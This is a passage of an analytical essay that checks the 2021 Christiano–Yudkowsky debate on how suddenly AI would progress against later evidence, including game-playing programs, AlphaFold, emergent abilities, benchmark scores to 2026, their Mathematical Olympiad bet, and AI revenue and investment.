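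Ordinary growth in 2025 doesn't settle the dispute, because no one involved expected the AI systems of that time to double the economy in a few years. Christiano's view would be hard to defend if AI could do most office work and growth stayed the same for years afterwards. Yudkowsky's would be hard to defend if moderately capable AI spread through heavily regulated industries and growth rose to 10 or 20 per cent a year without a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor would have trouble explaining either growth that fast or a sudden catastrophe.

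### Powerful models that few people can use

Developers sometimes hold back their best models, which creates a gap between what AI can do and what people do with it. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI said it would not release anything with that level of mathematical ability for many months. Google DeepMind achieved the same score, then gave its competition model to a small group of mathematicians and sold subscribers a faster but weaker version.

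Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It announced the model but did not release it to the public, because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws. It gave a limited group of companies and other organisations access so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic chose to restrict access, though no law required it to.

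In 2021, Christiano expected the usefulness of AI programming tools to rise smoothly, but with the size of each step depending on arbitrary decisions about when to release them. If a model's score rises by one point a month, a developer that releases every version gives customers twelve small improvements a year, while one that waits until December gives them a single improvement of twelve points. The best AI in the world improves at the same rate in both cases, but in the second only the developer sees the gradual progress.

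Mythos Preview also resembles the research prototype that Yudkowsky described, since it was ahead of anything Anthropic was selling. But Anthropic had been selling somewhat weaker models for years, and it announced this one publicly. A prototype that fully matched Yudkowsky's description would be much further ahead of the products on sale, and outsiders might not know it existed.

Narayanan worries that restrictions make shocks more sudden. He told Cotra that if weak models spread widely, people can develop something like an immune system and strengthen it as the models improve, but if the first model to escape is a very strong one, they will have had no practice. In his presentation, he makes the same argument against nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in a few hands.

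Whether he is right about a particular model depends on how people use the delay. Software companies can fix a flaw within days or weeks of learning about it, so a few months of restricted access could make the eventual shock smaller. Protection against pandemics takes much longer to build. Cotra asked Narayanan what he would do if a trial unexpectedly showed that AI could talk random high school students through making smallpox. He said he could see a case for some kind of pause if the evidence was strong and freely downloadable models were less capable. DeepSeek took only months to match o1 with a model anyone could download, so a single company may not be able to restrict such an ability for long.

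A developer can also restrict customers' access to a model without restricting its own staff's. Staff can use an unreleased model to write code, run experiments and train its successor while outsiders still use the previous model. Anthropic's estimate that AI had made its staff about four times as productive came from people who could use Mythos Preview when almost nobody outside the company could.

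## How smooth measured AI progress has been

AI's own record is a more direct test of whether the field moves in jumps. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about that record in September 2021. Yudkowsky gave AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2 and the transformer, the network design behind almost all modern language models, as examples of sudden progress. Two months later he added EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from very little practice. Christiano agreed that some of these results were ahead of schedule, but thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating how far ahead they were.

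### Go and chess

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace 2020) reports that Go programs took more than thirty years to get from human beginner level to the level of the best players. DeepMind's programs covered the last part of that range, and went well beyond it, in about two years. The table uses DeepMind's (2017) approximate ratings and Christiano's estimate that Go programs had previously gained about 200 points a year. A player rated 200 points above another should win about three games in four.

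| Program | Date | Rating | Gain over the row above, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | Before AlphaGo | 1,900 | |
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,100 | 6 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,700 | 3 |
| AlphaGo Master | Early 2017 | 4,800 | 5.5 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | Over 5,000 | Over 1 |

About two-fifths of the gain came after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. It ran on just four of Google's AI chips, so the later gains did not come from using more hardware during play.

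Christiano's estimate of the jump grew as he looked more closely. On 14 September he called it "more like a few years". A week later, in Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he estimated it in stones, the unit Go players use to measure differences in strength. Go programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the programs of 2012, and about one of those stones came from extra computing power. That was close to the old trend, but the best later version was about eight stones stronger still.

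Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had looked back and picked stones as the unit because they made AlphaGo's result seem predictable, and he asked what the history of chess would look like in pawn handicaps. Christiano answered that a stone here meant about 230 rating points, and that his graph of the old trend dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, which means the unit wasn't chosen in hindsight. But Yudkowsky was right that the estimate needed checking in another unit. When Christiano redid the calculation in rating points, his estimate of how far AlphaGo was ahead of schedule rose from about five years to about ten.

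People who extrapolated the old trend before AlphaGo also reached very different dates. In 2011 a Go programmer expected programs to overtake the best humans in about four years, and AlphaGo did so a year later than that. In 2014 Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* suggested that it might take another decade, but AlphaGo did it about eight years sooner.

A gap in the data makes the 2016 jump in Go ratings look sharper. *CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita 2020) plots results from a server where Go programs play each other. Ratings on the full-sized board rose slowly until 2012, then jumped in 2016, when programmers introduced deep learning. But the server was down from 2012 to 2015. Ordinary progress of 200 points a year would have added 600 to 800 points over those three or four years, and the graph would have shown this as a single step.

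Christiano attributes the real jump to a large laboratory replacing lone programmers. One person had written most of Zen, one of the strongest earlier Go programs, while AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people and Google's computers. Yudkowsky accepts this description but draws a different lesson from it. He says companies were already spending billions on better software in 2015, yet no other medium-sized team with that kind of backing was building anything like AlphaGo.

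AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* applies the same method to chess, a busier field, using ratings from a Swedish association that plays chess programs against one another on standard computers. The largest jump between 1984 and 2018 came in 2008 and equaled four years of progress, though part of it came from the association's switch to faster computers that year. Yudkowsky had guessed that chess progress would speed up around Deep Blue, level off, and jump again with DeepMind's programs. The Swedish ratings can't be used to test the first part of his guess because they don't include Deep Blue, which ran on special chips.

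In December 2017 AlphaZero, DeepMind's general version of its Go program, played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, the leading conventional program. It won 28, drew 72 and lost none. That score corresponds to a lead of about 100 rating points, or roughly two years of progress at the pace of the Swedish rating list of chess programs. By November 2024, Stockfish stood at 3,586 on the list and Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero, at 3,582 (Adrien 2024). By then Stockfish had added a small neural network of its own.

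The same approach therefore put Go about ten years ahead of its trend and chess about two. Christiano would expect this difference, since programmers had worked far harder on chess. But chess also had less room for a jump. Programs had been beating every human for more than a decade, and the best ones draw most of their games against each other, which keeps their ratings close together no matter how much one of them improves.

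### AlphaFold 2

Researchers score predictions of protein structure from 0 to 100. In the hardest category of their contest, for proteins with no known relative to use as a template, the best team's median score was about 40 in 2016. The first AlphaFold raised it to 59 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 raised it to 87 in 2020.

Extending the line from 2016 to 2018 gives an expected score of 78 in 2020, and AlphaFold 2 was only about a year ahead of that. But the line is that steep because of DeepMind's first entry, the original AlphaFold. Progress had been slow in the decade before it, and at that earlier rate the gains from the two programs together would have taken decades. Whether AlphaFold 2 was a small jump or an enormous one depends on whether we count the first AlphaFold as part of the trend or part of the jump.

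Yudkowsky emphasizes that the first AlphaFold contained many of the same ideas, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape. Researchers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to laboratory measurement, and AlphaFold 2's median across all the proteins in the contest was 92. The gain from 59 to 87 therefore mattered much more to users than the gain from 40 to 59.

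Christiano's guess that the program had little value now looks wrong, at least for science. By 2022 DeepMind had published predicted structures for about 200 million proteins, and two of AlphaFold's creators shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. His claim about money is harder to refute, because drugs take many years to develop and DeepMind gave the predictions away.

### The transformer

Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, in *Attention Is All You Need*, as a better way to translate text. On a standard test of English-to-German translation, the best score had already risen from 20.7 in 2014 to 26.4, a little under two points a year. The transformer scored 28.4, a gain equal to about one year of progress at that rate.

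Measuring progress by the computing power needed for training gives a different picture. A smaller version of the transformer scored 27.3, already a record, with less than a twentieth of the computing power used to train the previous best system. A team at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the transformer had saved about as much computing power as two years of ordinary improvements in methods.

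Christiano told Yudkowsky that he didn't think transformers made the graphs jump much. In a later conversation (Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021), he said transformers were not very visible on a graph of translation quality over time. Yudkowsky replied that some earlier advances in training deep networks would not show up on a graph either, but that nobody could reproduce modern results without what came after them.

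Christiano himself had pointed out that transformers arrived before people started testing models on the tasks where they help most. Yudkowsky took up this point because his view allows the decisive technology to make little difference on existing tests and then improve much faster on tasks that few people are working on. Later evidence partly supports this. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with the older networks they replaced and found that the transformer's advantage grows with computing power. A modest gain in 2017 became a huge one once companies built far larger models. The larger gain still took several years to arrive, as companies spent more, and rivals could anticipate it.

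### EfficientZero

EfficientZero learned each of 26 Atari games from about two hours of play. On a scale where random play is 0 and a human tester's score is 100, its median was 116, compared with 42 for the previous best program. Yudkowsky said this looked like a "straight-up" falsification of Christiano's view, at the frontier of what he considered the most AGI-like part of the field.

Christiano also argued that methods should be compared by how much practice the older one would have needed to do as well, rather than by their scores. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that MuZero, the DeepMind program on which EfficientZero was based, would have needed about four times as much practice to match EfficientZero. Christiano thought the true figure was probably higher, but was willing to reason from four. He guessed that MuZero was a twofold improvement on the best method of a year earlier, which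 was itself about a fourfold improvement on the one before.

On those guesses, the field had been improving about 2.8 times a year, so a fourfold gain equaled about sixteen months of progress and arrived roughly four months early. Even a tenfold gain would have equaled only a little over two years. Christiano also found that the best program at learning from so little play had been SPR, from a small academic group, rather than MuZero. Simply combining SPR's way of predicting the game with MuZero's way of planning would already have beaten SPR's record by a wide margin.

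Beth Barnes, an AI researcher who joined the discussion, found it odd that DeepMind hadn't tried EfficientZero's main idea, since people were already discussing it around 2018. Christiano said he would have been more surprised if DeepMind had made a serious effort and failed. In that case, he would have given a new project of similar size only a 10 to 20 per cent chance of big progress. He doubted that DeepMind had tried very hard, because learning Atari games in two hours has almost no economic value.

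Yudkowsky's strongest argument here is his reply that if a result doesn't count because few people were working on the problem, the last step to AGI may also come from a method that few people have worked on since an earlier prototype. Christiano agreed that his view depends on this not happening. He expected work on anything close to transformative AI to be at least a thousand times less neglected than EfficientZero's research area.

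Yudkowsky had earlier posted a graph of AI records as a small piece of evidence for Christiano's view, though most of those records, like EfficientZero, had no commercial value. If nobody should learn much from EfficientZero, he said, nobody should learn much from the smooth records. Christiano replied that he gives events like EfficientZero perhaps a 10 per cent chance, so one case proves little. At that rate, someone who followed fifty such benchmarks would expect about five surprises of this size, and would need to see many more than five before concluding that Christiano was wrong.

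### Sudden abilities in language models

Yudkowsky asked Christiano how he would measure the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and whether any measure would capture the change that many people felt. Researchers had one good measure, the error that language models make in predicting text, which falls smoothly as developers add data, computing power and parameters. But scores on particular tasks sometimes stay near zero through many increases in model size and then rise sharply.

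Jason Wei and colleagues collected such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' scores. GPT-3 models, for instance, could do almost no three-digit addition until they reached 13 billion parameters, and the largest, with 175 billion, got most sums right. On an exam covering dozens of subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while those with 70 billion or more did much better.

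The way researchers score a task can produce a leap like this. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model succeeds only if it gets all of them right.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.98 | 9.8 | 82% |

The average number of correct steps rises 40%, from 7 to 9.8, while the share of perfect answers rises almost thirtyfold. A researcher who gave credit only for perfect answers would see an ability appear where there had been almost none.

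Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that the way models are scored explains many of the reported leaps. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits it got wrong, and the sudden improvement became gradual. They also used larger tests. A model that gets one sum in a thousand right will score zero on a test of 100 sums about nine times in ten, but it will get about ten right on a test of 10,000. In a large public collection of tasks, more than 92 per cent of the apparent leaps occurred under two scoring rules, one that required an exact match and one that gave credit only when the model ranked the right choice first. They also produced similar leaps in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

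"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" shows that a model's score can jump without a sudden change inside the model. The jump may still matter in practice. A bank has no use for software that gets nine digits out of ten right, so a score that gives no credit for partly correct answers may be the one that matches the model's practical value. In the terms Yudkowsky used in 2021, a smooth change in cognition can still produce a sudden change in impact.

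Later work has found thresholds that remain even under scores that give partial credit. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained models of several sizes and compared them by prediction error instead of size. In their 2024 results, models did no better than guessing on several exams until their error fell below a certain point, and then improved steadily. Because the improvement was gradual after its abrupt start, a developer who trained models in small enough steps would have seen small gains before large ones.

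Researchers have also become better at predicting these abilities. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it accurately predicted how well the model would do on a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. A forecast made in advance is better evidence of smooth progress than a curve redrawn afterward. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues found that giving small models extra training on a task makes its threshold appear earlier, which let them predict an ability in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. But companies sometimes increase computing power by more than that from one generation to the next, so the method may not predict the next generation's abilities.

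Performance on multiple-choice tests remains difficult to forecast. In 2024, Schaeffer and another group of colleagues traced part of the problem to the wrong answers. A larger model may give the right answer a higher probability and still fail the question, because it has raised the probability of one wrong answer even more. A forecaster would have to predict how the probability of every option changes.

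### The record up to late 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the broadest measure of recent AI progress. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of many benchmarks, then gives each model the single score that best fits its results. It fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a point has no meaning outside the index.

GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, OpenAI's o1 about 142 in December 2024, and GPT-5 150 in August 2025. OpenAI's latest flagship, GPT-6 Astra, reached 167 in September 2026 (Epoch AI, *GPT-6 Astra*, September 2026). In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score had grown about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. A later Epoch analysis, with data to September 2026, found a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. The 17-point gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra is equivalent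 to about 16 points a year.

Progress on the index therefore changed speed once and has been fairly steady since. That change is not a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition, because no single model was many years ahead. But a forecaster who had extended the slower trend from April 2024 would still have been more than two years behind by September 2026.

METR's time horizons show much faster growth because they use a different kind of unit, the length of the tasks that AI can complete. METR gives AI agents tasks, mostly in software, and measures length by how long skilled people need for the same work. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put GPT-4's horizon at under 4 minutes, GPT-5's at 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's at 320 minutes. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since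 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. Later estimates by other groups put the doubling time at about four months.

The steps between individual models have been modest against this trend. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, a little more than double that of Opus 4.5, which was released about ten weeks earlier. Opus 4.6 was about a month ahead of schedule if horizons double every 89 days, and about five months ahead at the slower pace since 2019. The error ranges on both models' horizons are wide enough that Opus 4.6 may not have been ahead at all.

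In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, but warned that it could not reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours with its current tasks. A model that succeeds at nearly all the long tasks in a test might have a true horizon of 20 hours or 200, so we can no longer tell from METR's graph whether the newest models are on trend or far above it.

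Single benchmarks have moved much more suddenly than either measure. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

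The foundation published a second result for GPT-6 Astra that day, of 99.9 per cent, using a different harness, the software that passes information between the model and the test. The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which it uses to compare companies. The higher one came from a harness with features that OpenAI had designed to help the model manage what it keeps in memory. Changing the harness added 37 points, slightly more than the 33 points between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Anyone who plotted 30 per cent in July and 99.9 per cent in September would wrongly credit the model with the gain from the harness, although users who have the better harness do get the better performance.

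Corrections to a test can have a similar effect. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score was about 5 per cent when that tier launched in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026. Between those dates, Epoch AI revised the test after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, June 2026). Models clearly improved a great deal, but the two scores come from different sets of problems.

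Errors in a test can also hide progress. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, and found that at least 59 per cent had checks that rejected correct solutions. Those problems made up about 16 per cent of the whole test. A model that solved every problem correctly might have scored only about 84 per cent, and its maker might have concluded that progress had stalled.

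### How averages, floors and dates change the picture

An index can rise smoothly even if every ability it measures arrives suddenly. If ten benchmarks each jump from 0 to 100 in a different month of a ten-month period, their average rises by ten points every month. In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that a language model learns a huge number of small skills, each fairly abruptly, and that its overall prediction error falls smoothly because it learns them at different times.

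There is direct evidence for at least one such skill. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found that small language models suddenly develop circuits for continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. As the circuits form, the models become much better at using what they have just read, and their prediction error curve has a small bump. In a large model, a sudden gain in one narrow skill would be far too small to see in the total prediction error.

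The steady rise of Epoch's index is therefore good evidence that general ability has not jumped, since such a jump would raise scores on many benchmarks at once, but it is weak evidence about any particular ability. If an index weighted forty benchmarks equally and the score on one went from 0 to 100 overnight, the average would rise by 2.5 points, about what Epoch's index gains in two months. An ability that no benchmark measures could jump without changing the index at all.

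Score floors make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a model's odds of solving each problem on a test start at 1 to 1,000 and rise tenfold every two months. Its successive scores would be about 0.1, 1, 9, 50, 91 and 99 per cent. The score would rise by about 9 percentage points in the first four months and 82 in the next four, though the odds improved at the same rate throughout.

The results on ARC-AGI-3 fit this pattern quite well. If we treat the scores as chances of success, the odds rose about 86-fold in the four months to July and almost fourfold in the next six weeks, which is roughly tenfold every two months in both periods. Three scores can't establish a trend, and the first is so close to zero that a small error in it would change the calculation. But they show that a benchmark score can go from almost nothing to more than half in under six months without any sudden acceleration.

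The result of this calculation depends on how we date the scores. Claude Opus 4.6, which set the record of 0.5 per cent, came out in February, before the test existed. If we count from the model's release instead of the test's, the first period lasts about five and a half months. The odds took nearly three months to rise tenfold in that period, and a little over two months in the next. Progress that looked steady when counted from the test's release now seems to be speeding up.

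The timing of some results depends on schedules unrelated to research. The protein contest takes place every two years, so even steady progress appears there in two-year steps. A company may also finish a model months before releasing it, or test several versions privately and publish only the best. These decisions also affect the scientific record, because outsiders usually learn when a company announced an ability but seldom when one of its models first had it.

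## What each side forecast in 2021, and what happened

Readers can now check much of what Christiano and Yudkowsky said five years ago about the near future. Christiano wanted them to be able to do this. In their September 2021 debate, he complained that Yudkowsky kept describing people like Christiano as caught off guard by events, without saying in advance what Yudkowsky himself expected.

### Why they struggled to find a bet

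Yudkowsky and Christiano both forecast the next few years mostly by extending existing trends. In a comment on their log, Yudkowsky described his own story as business as usual until the world starts to end sharply, and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two worlds look the same until you are dead. Christiano proposed betting that world output would grow by 10 per cent in a single year before any catastrophe, but Yudkowsky could win that bet only once the world was ending.

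In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a post from early 2022, Christiano tried to get around this. He gave a 25 per cent chance that automation would bring four consecutive years of growth above 10 per cent before 2045. Yudkowsky would win early if growth jumped to 50 per cent right after a year below 10 per cent. Christiano admitted that even this version might pay out only just before the end.

Yudkowsky also expected a wider range of outcomes. He said he should not be very surprised if coding tools like Codex stagnated for five years, or if they improved sharply within two and programmers everywhere adopted them. He offered to bet on "literally anything else" if Christiano named one path for Codex. Christiano declined because he would be more surprised than Yudkowsky only if a product made a big jump in value, not if it failed to make money.

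Suppose Christiano gives a 10 per cent chance of a big jump in some field each year, and Yudkowsky gives 20 per cent. A year with a jump would double the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's view, while a quiet year would multiply the odds in favour of Christiano's by only 1.125, so it would take about six quiet years to cancel one jump. Yudkowsky expected their forecasting scores to follow this pattern, with Christiano gaining a little in most weeks and Yudkowsky winning back more every year or two.

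Christiano won the first small point within weeks, over the Atari-playing program EfficientZero. Its gain was much smaller than Yudkowsky had first thought, and DeepMind published similar results almost immediately. In his log with Christiano, Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was ordinary progress for software and conceded "a Bayes point".

### The Mathematical Olympiad wager

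The only bet they agreed on was about the International Mathematical Olympiad. In November 2021, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave AI about an 8 per cent chance of winning gold by 2025. Yudkowsky thought this was too low and doubled it. Christiano first said 4 per cent, then went up to 8 after looking through ten years of past papers and finding that contestants sometimes win gold by solving only four of the six problems.

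The terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* required an AI built before the contest to be capable of winning gold within the human time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano made a separate forecast about the hardest problem, which he defined as problem 6 by default. It would be problem 3 instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics.

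| Event, 2022 to 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI capable of gold | 8% | 16% | Yes, in 2025 |
| AI solves the hardest problem | 4% | No forecast | No |

Yudkowsky and Christiano staked reputation rather than money. Yudkowsky had thought an AI gold medal twice as likely as Christiano had, so Christiano suggested that anyone who had trusted them equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano if AI won gold, and Christiano about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky if it didn't. He later moved this advice to a footnote because neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

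OpenAI announced its gold-level result on 19 July 2025, and Google DeepMind followed two days later. Each company's model scored 35 out of 42 points, the threshold for gold, within the time limits. Three former medallists marked OpenAI's proofs for the company, while the contest's coordinators marked DeepMind's. Christiano had worried about confusion between "before the 2025 IMO" and "end of 2025" on the page of a prediction market about the wager, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The results came so soon after the exam that the difference hardly mattered. The market resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, and Christiano confirmed it.

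Christiano's other forecast held, but only because of his rule for choosing which problem counted. Neither model solved problem 6 in 2025. In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof had solved problem 6, which only five human contestants solved. But that problem was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so the rule chose problem 3, which AlphaProof didn't solve. DeepMind's programs also took up to three days on some problems that year, far beyond the time limit.

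Yudkowsky's 16 per cent was the better forecast, but he still thought gold was unlikely. Both men did better than most superforecasters, who are people with a good record of prediction. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of gold by 2025, and experts in the subject gave it 8.6 per cent.

Progress toward gold looks fairly gradual. In January 2024, DeepMind showed a program that solved 25 of 30 past geometry problems. Later that year its programs scored 28 points, one short of the threshold for gold, and the next year's result was better by one problem. The score rose faster than Christiano expected, but each better system followed a slightly worse one, as his view requires.

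Some evidence supports the other side. The 2024 programs needed people to translate the problems into a formal language, while the 2025 models read them in English and finished on time, so the improvement was bigger than the seven-point difference in scores. Publicly available models were also far behind. When the research group MathArena tested them on the 2025 problems, the best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned about 13 points, not enough for bronze. The unreleased models therefore look like the powerful prototype that Yudkowsky expects. But within days Yichen Huang and Lin Yang reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve five of the six problems if they had it check and rewrite its own proofs.

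Christiano had warned that the bet would be weak evidence about crowded fields, because few people had worked on theorem proving and there was almost no trend to extend. Even so, he expected a gold medal to raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to about 40 per cent. He reasoned that it would show that AI was limited more by how hard people tried than by the slow growth of models. The gold medal came years early, but it followed a near miss the year before, so it is good evidence for shorter timelines and rather weak evidence for jumps.

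### Coding tools

Christiano's most precise commercial forecast was that Codex's revenue would rise quickly to somewhere below $10 million a year, then double annually. Microsoft's GitHub began charging for Copilot, a coding assistant built on Codex, in June 2022. The table starts his forecast at its upper limit of $10 million in 2022 and compares it with the revenue of individual products.

| Date | Christiano's forecast | What one product earned, as an annual rate |
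|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | $20 million | Over $100 million (Copilot) |
| November 2025 | $80 million | $1 billion (Claude Code) |
| February 2026 | $160 million | Over $2.5 billion (Claude Code) |

None of these figures comes from audited accounts. The first is the million paying users that Microsoft reported, times Copilot's lowest yearly price of $100. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits programs on its own, reported the others. They are annualised, meaning that the company scaled up revenue from a recent short period to a full year. But the gap between Christiano's path and these figures is much too large for accounting to explain. On his path, coding tools would have reached $2.5 billion a year in about 2030, and Claude Code alone reached it about four years earlier.

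He was more accurate about the shape of the curve. Revenue in the market as a whole grew over four years and across several products, at a pace well above doubling. Claude Code went from nothing to $1 billion within a year of its first release, but customers were already spending heavily on Copilot and on Cursor, another coding tool. Cursor's maker reported annualised revenue of $100 million in January 2025 and over $1 billion that November.

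Yudkowsky said that if he had to bet on a big jump in income, he would choose something lightly regulated, "like Codex or anime waifus" (romantic chatbots). Codex was a good choice, since coding tools need no licence and have become one of the largest businesses in AI. But he was reluctant to bet at all, and he also said stagnation would not surprise him, so the opposite result would have fit his view too.

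Romantic chatbots have earned much less. In August 2025, the research firm Appfigures estimated that AI companion apps would bring in about $120 million that year, excluding website subscriptions and people who use general chatbots for company. Yudkowsky had imagined a hundred-billion-dollar industry and a loud moral panic within ten years, and the panic has come before the industry reached that size. In July 2026, the *South China Morning Post* reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* that Chinese companies were withdrawing such products before new regulations took effect.

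### Translation and self-driving cars

In November 2021 Yudkowsky asked Christiano for middle-of-the-range guesses about 2024. Christiano expected real-time text translation about as good as what an above-average bilingual person could type, at roughly one cent a word. He thought Google would probably have a large lead, and that the whole translation business would earn only tens of millions of dollars a year.

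His forecast was about right on quality but far too high on price. At OpenAI's prices in May 2024, GPT-4o could translate several hundred words for a cent. His revenue forecast was probably too low, since investors valued DeepL, a German translation company, at $2 billion that month. Yudkowsky had thought that GPT-3 must understand language well enough for very good translation to be within reach. He was right, and the translation came mostly as a by-product of general models.

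Christiano gave Tesla a one-in-three chance of full self-driving by 2024. If Tesla failed, he gave Waymo a 10 per cent chance of having reached about half of the big American cities. He said he wasn't sure these numbers made sense, but they were good forecasts. Together they imply a 60 per cent chance that neither would happen, and neither did. At the end of 2024, Tesla's system still needed a driver's supervision, and Waymo offered rides to the general public in parts of three cities.

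### Nvidia

Christiano predicted that rivals would push down the high prices Nvidia charged, which was wrong. He also expected Nvidia's shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. He had lost on this bet over the previous year, when Nvidia rose 70 per cent and his semiconductor shares rose 50, but he said he liked it even more for the next year. He was narrowly right for those twelve months, as Nvidia's shares fell by about 40 per cent and those of TSMC, his suggested comparison, fell by about a third. But by the end of 2025, Nvidia's shares were worth more than eight times their September 2021 price, and TSMC's about two and a half times.

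Nvidia's markup also grew. According to its audited accounts, the company kept 65 per cent of its revenue after production costs in the year to January 2022 and 75 per cent three years later. This means the average price of its products rose from a little under three times their production cost to four times.

There are some signs of the competition Christiano expected. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's own AI chips. But Fortune reported in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (August 2026) that Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $89 billion in the quarter to July 2026, up from about $2.4 billion in the same quarter of 2021.

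That is about a 38-fold increase in five years, or slightly more than doubling every year. Revenue from data centres grew by at least half each year and never quite tripled in a single year. Christiano was wrong about who would profit from AI hardware, but spending on that hardware rose much as he expected AI spending to rise. Yudkowsky made no forecast about Nvidia, and said readers should be impressed if Christiano beat the market.

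### Investment and revenue

Christiano expected trillions of dollars to go into AI research and hardware before any takeoff, largely in hope of future profit, and he thought revenues would probably be in the trillions too. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his view. He thought investment would rise rapidly mainly if AI could make huge profits in a way that regulators could not block.

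Christiano's forecast about investment has clearly been more accurate so far. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the four companies' capital spending at $410 billion in 2025. Their plans for 2026 would bring the two-year total to over $1.1 trillion. Not all of this spending is for AI, and little of it is for research.

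Christiano also considered training runs costing $1 billion much more likely than Yudkowsky did. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in 2024 that companies were already training models at about that cost.

Revenue is much lower than investment, and the newest figures are the least reliable. Sherwood News (2026) reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025 (*OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*). Axios, citing unnamed sources, later reported a figure of nearly $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, September 2026). Reuters, citing a single source, reported more than $65 billion for Anthropic (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, August 2026). If both reports are right, the two companies' combined annualised revenue is about $135 billion, which is very large for firms of their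 age but far below trillions.

Neither company's revenue has made a large jump by AI Impacts' definition. The Business Times reported in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (August 2026) that OpenAI's run rate was over $40 billion, less than seven weeks before the Axios report. At OpenAI's earlier pace, growing from $40 billion to $70 billion would take about five and a half months, so the company reached $70 billion roughly four months early, assuming that both reports measured the same thing.

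Anthropic's fastest burst was similar. Amodei said that revenue and usage had grown at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, when the company had planned for tenfold (Clubic, *'It surprised us'*, May 2026). Revenue triples in three months at that rate and in nearly six at the planned rate, so the burst put Anthropic about three months ahead of its plan. That is much smaller than the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts looks for, though managers who have to find enough chips will feel it as a shock.

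### Later verdicts

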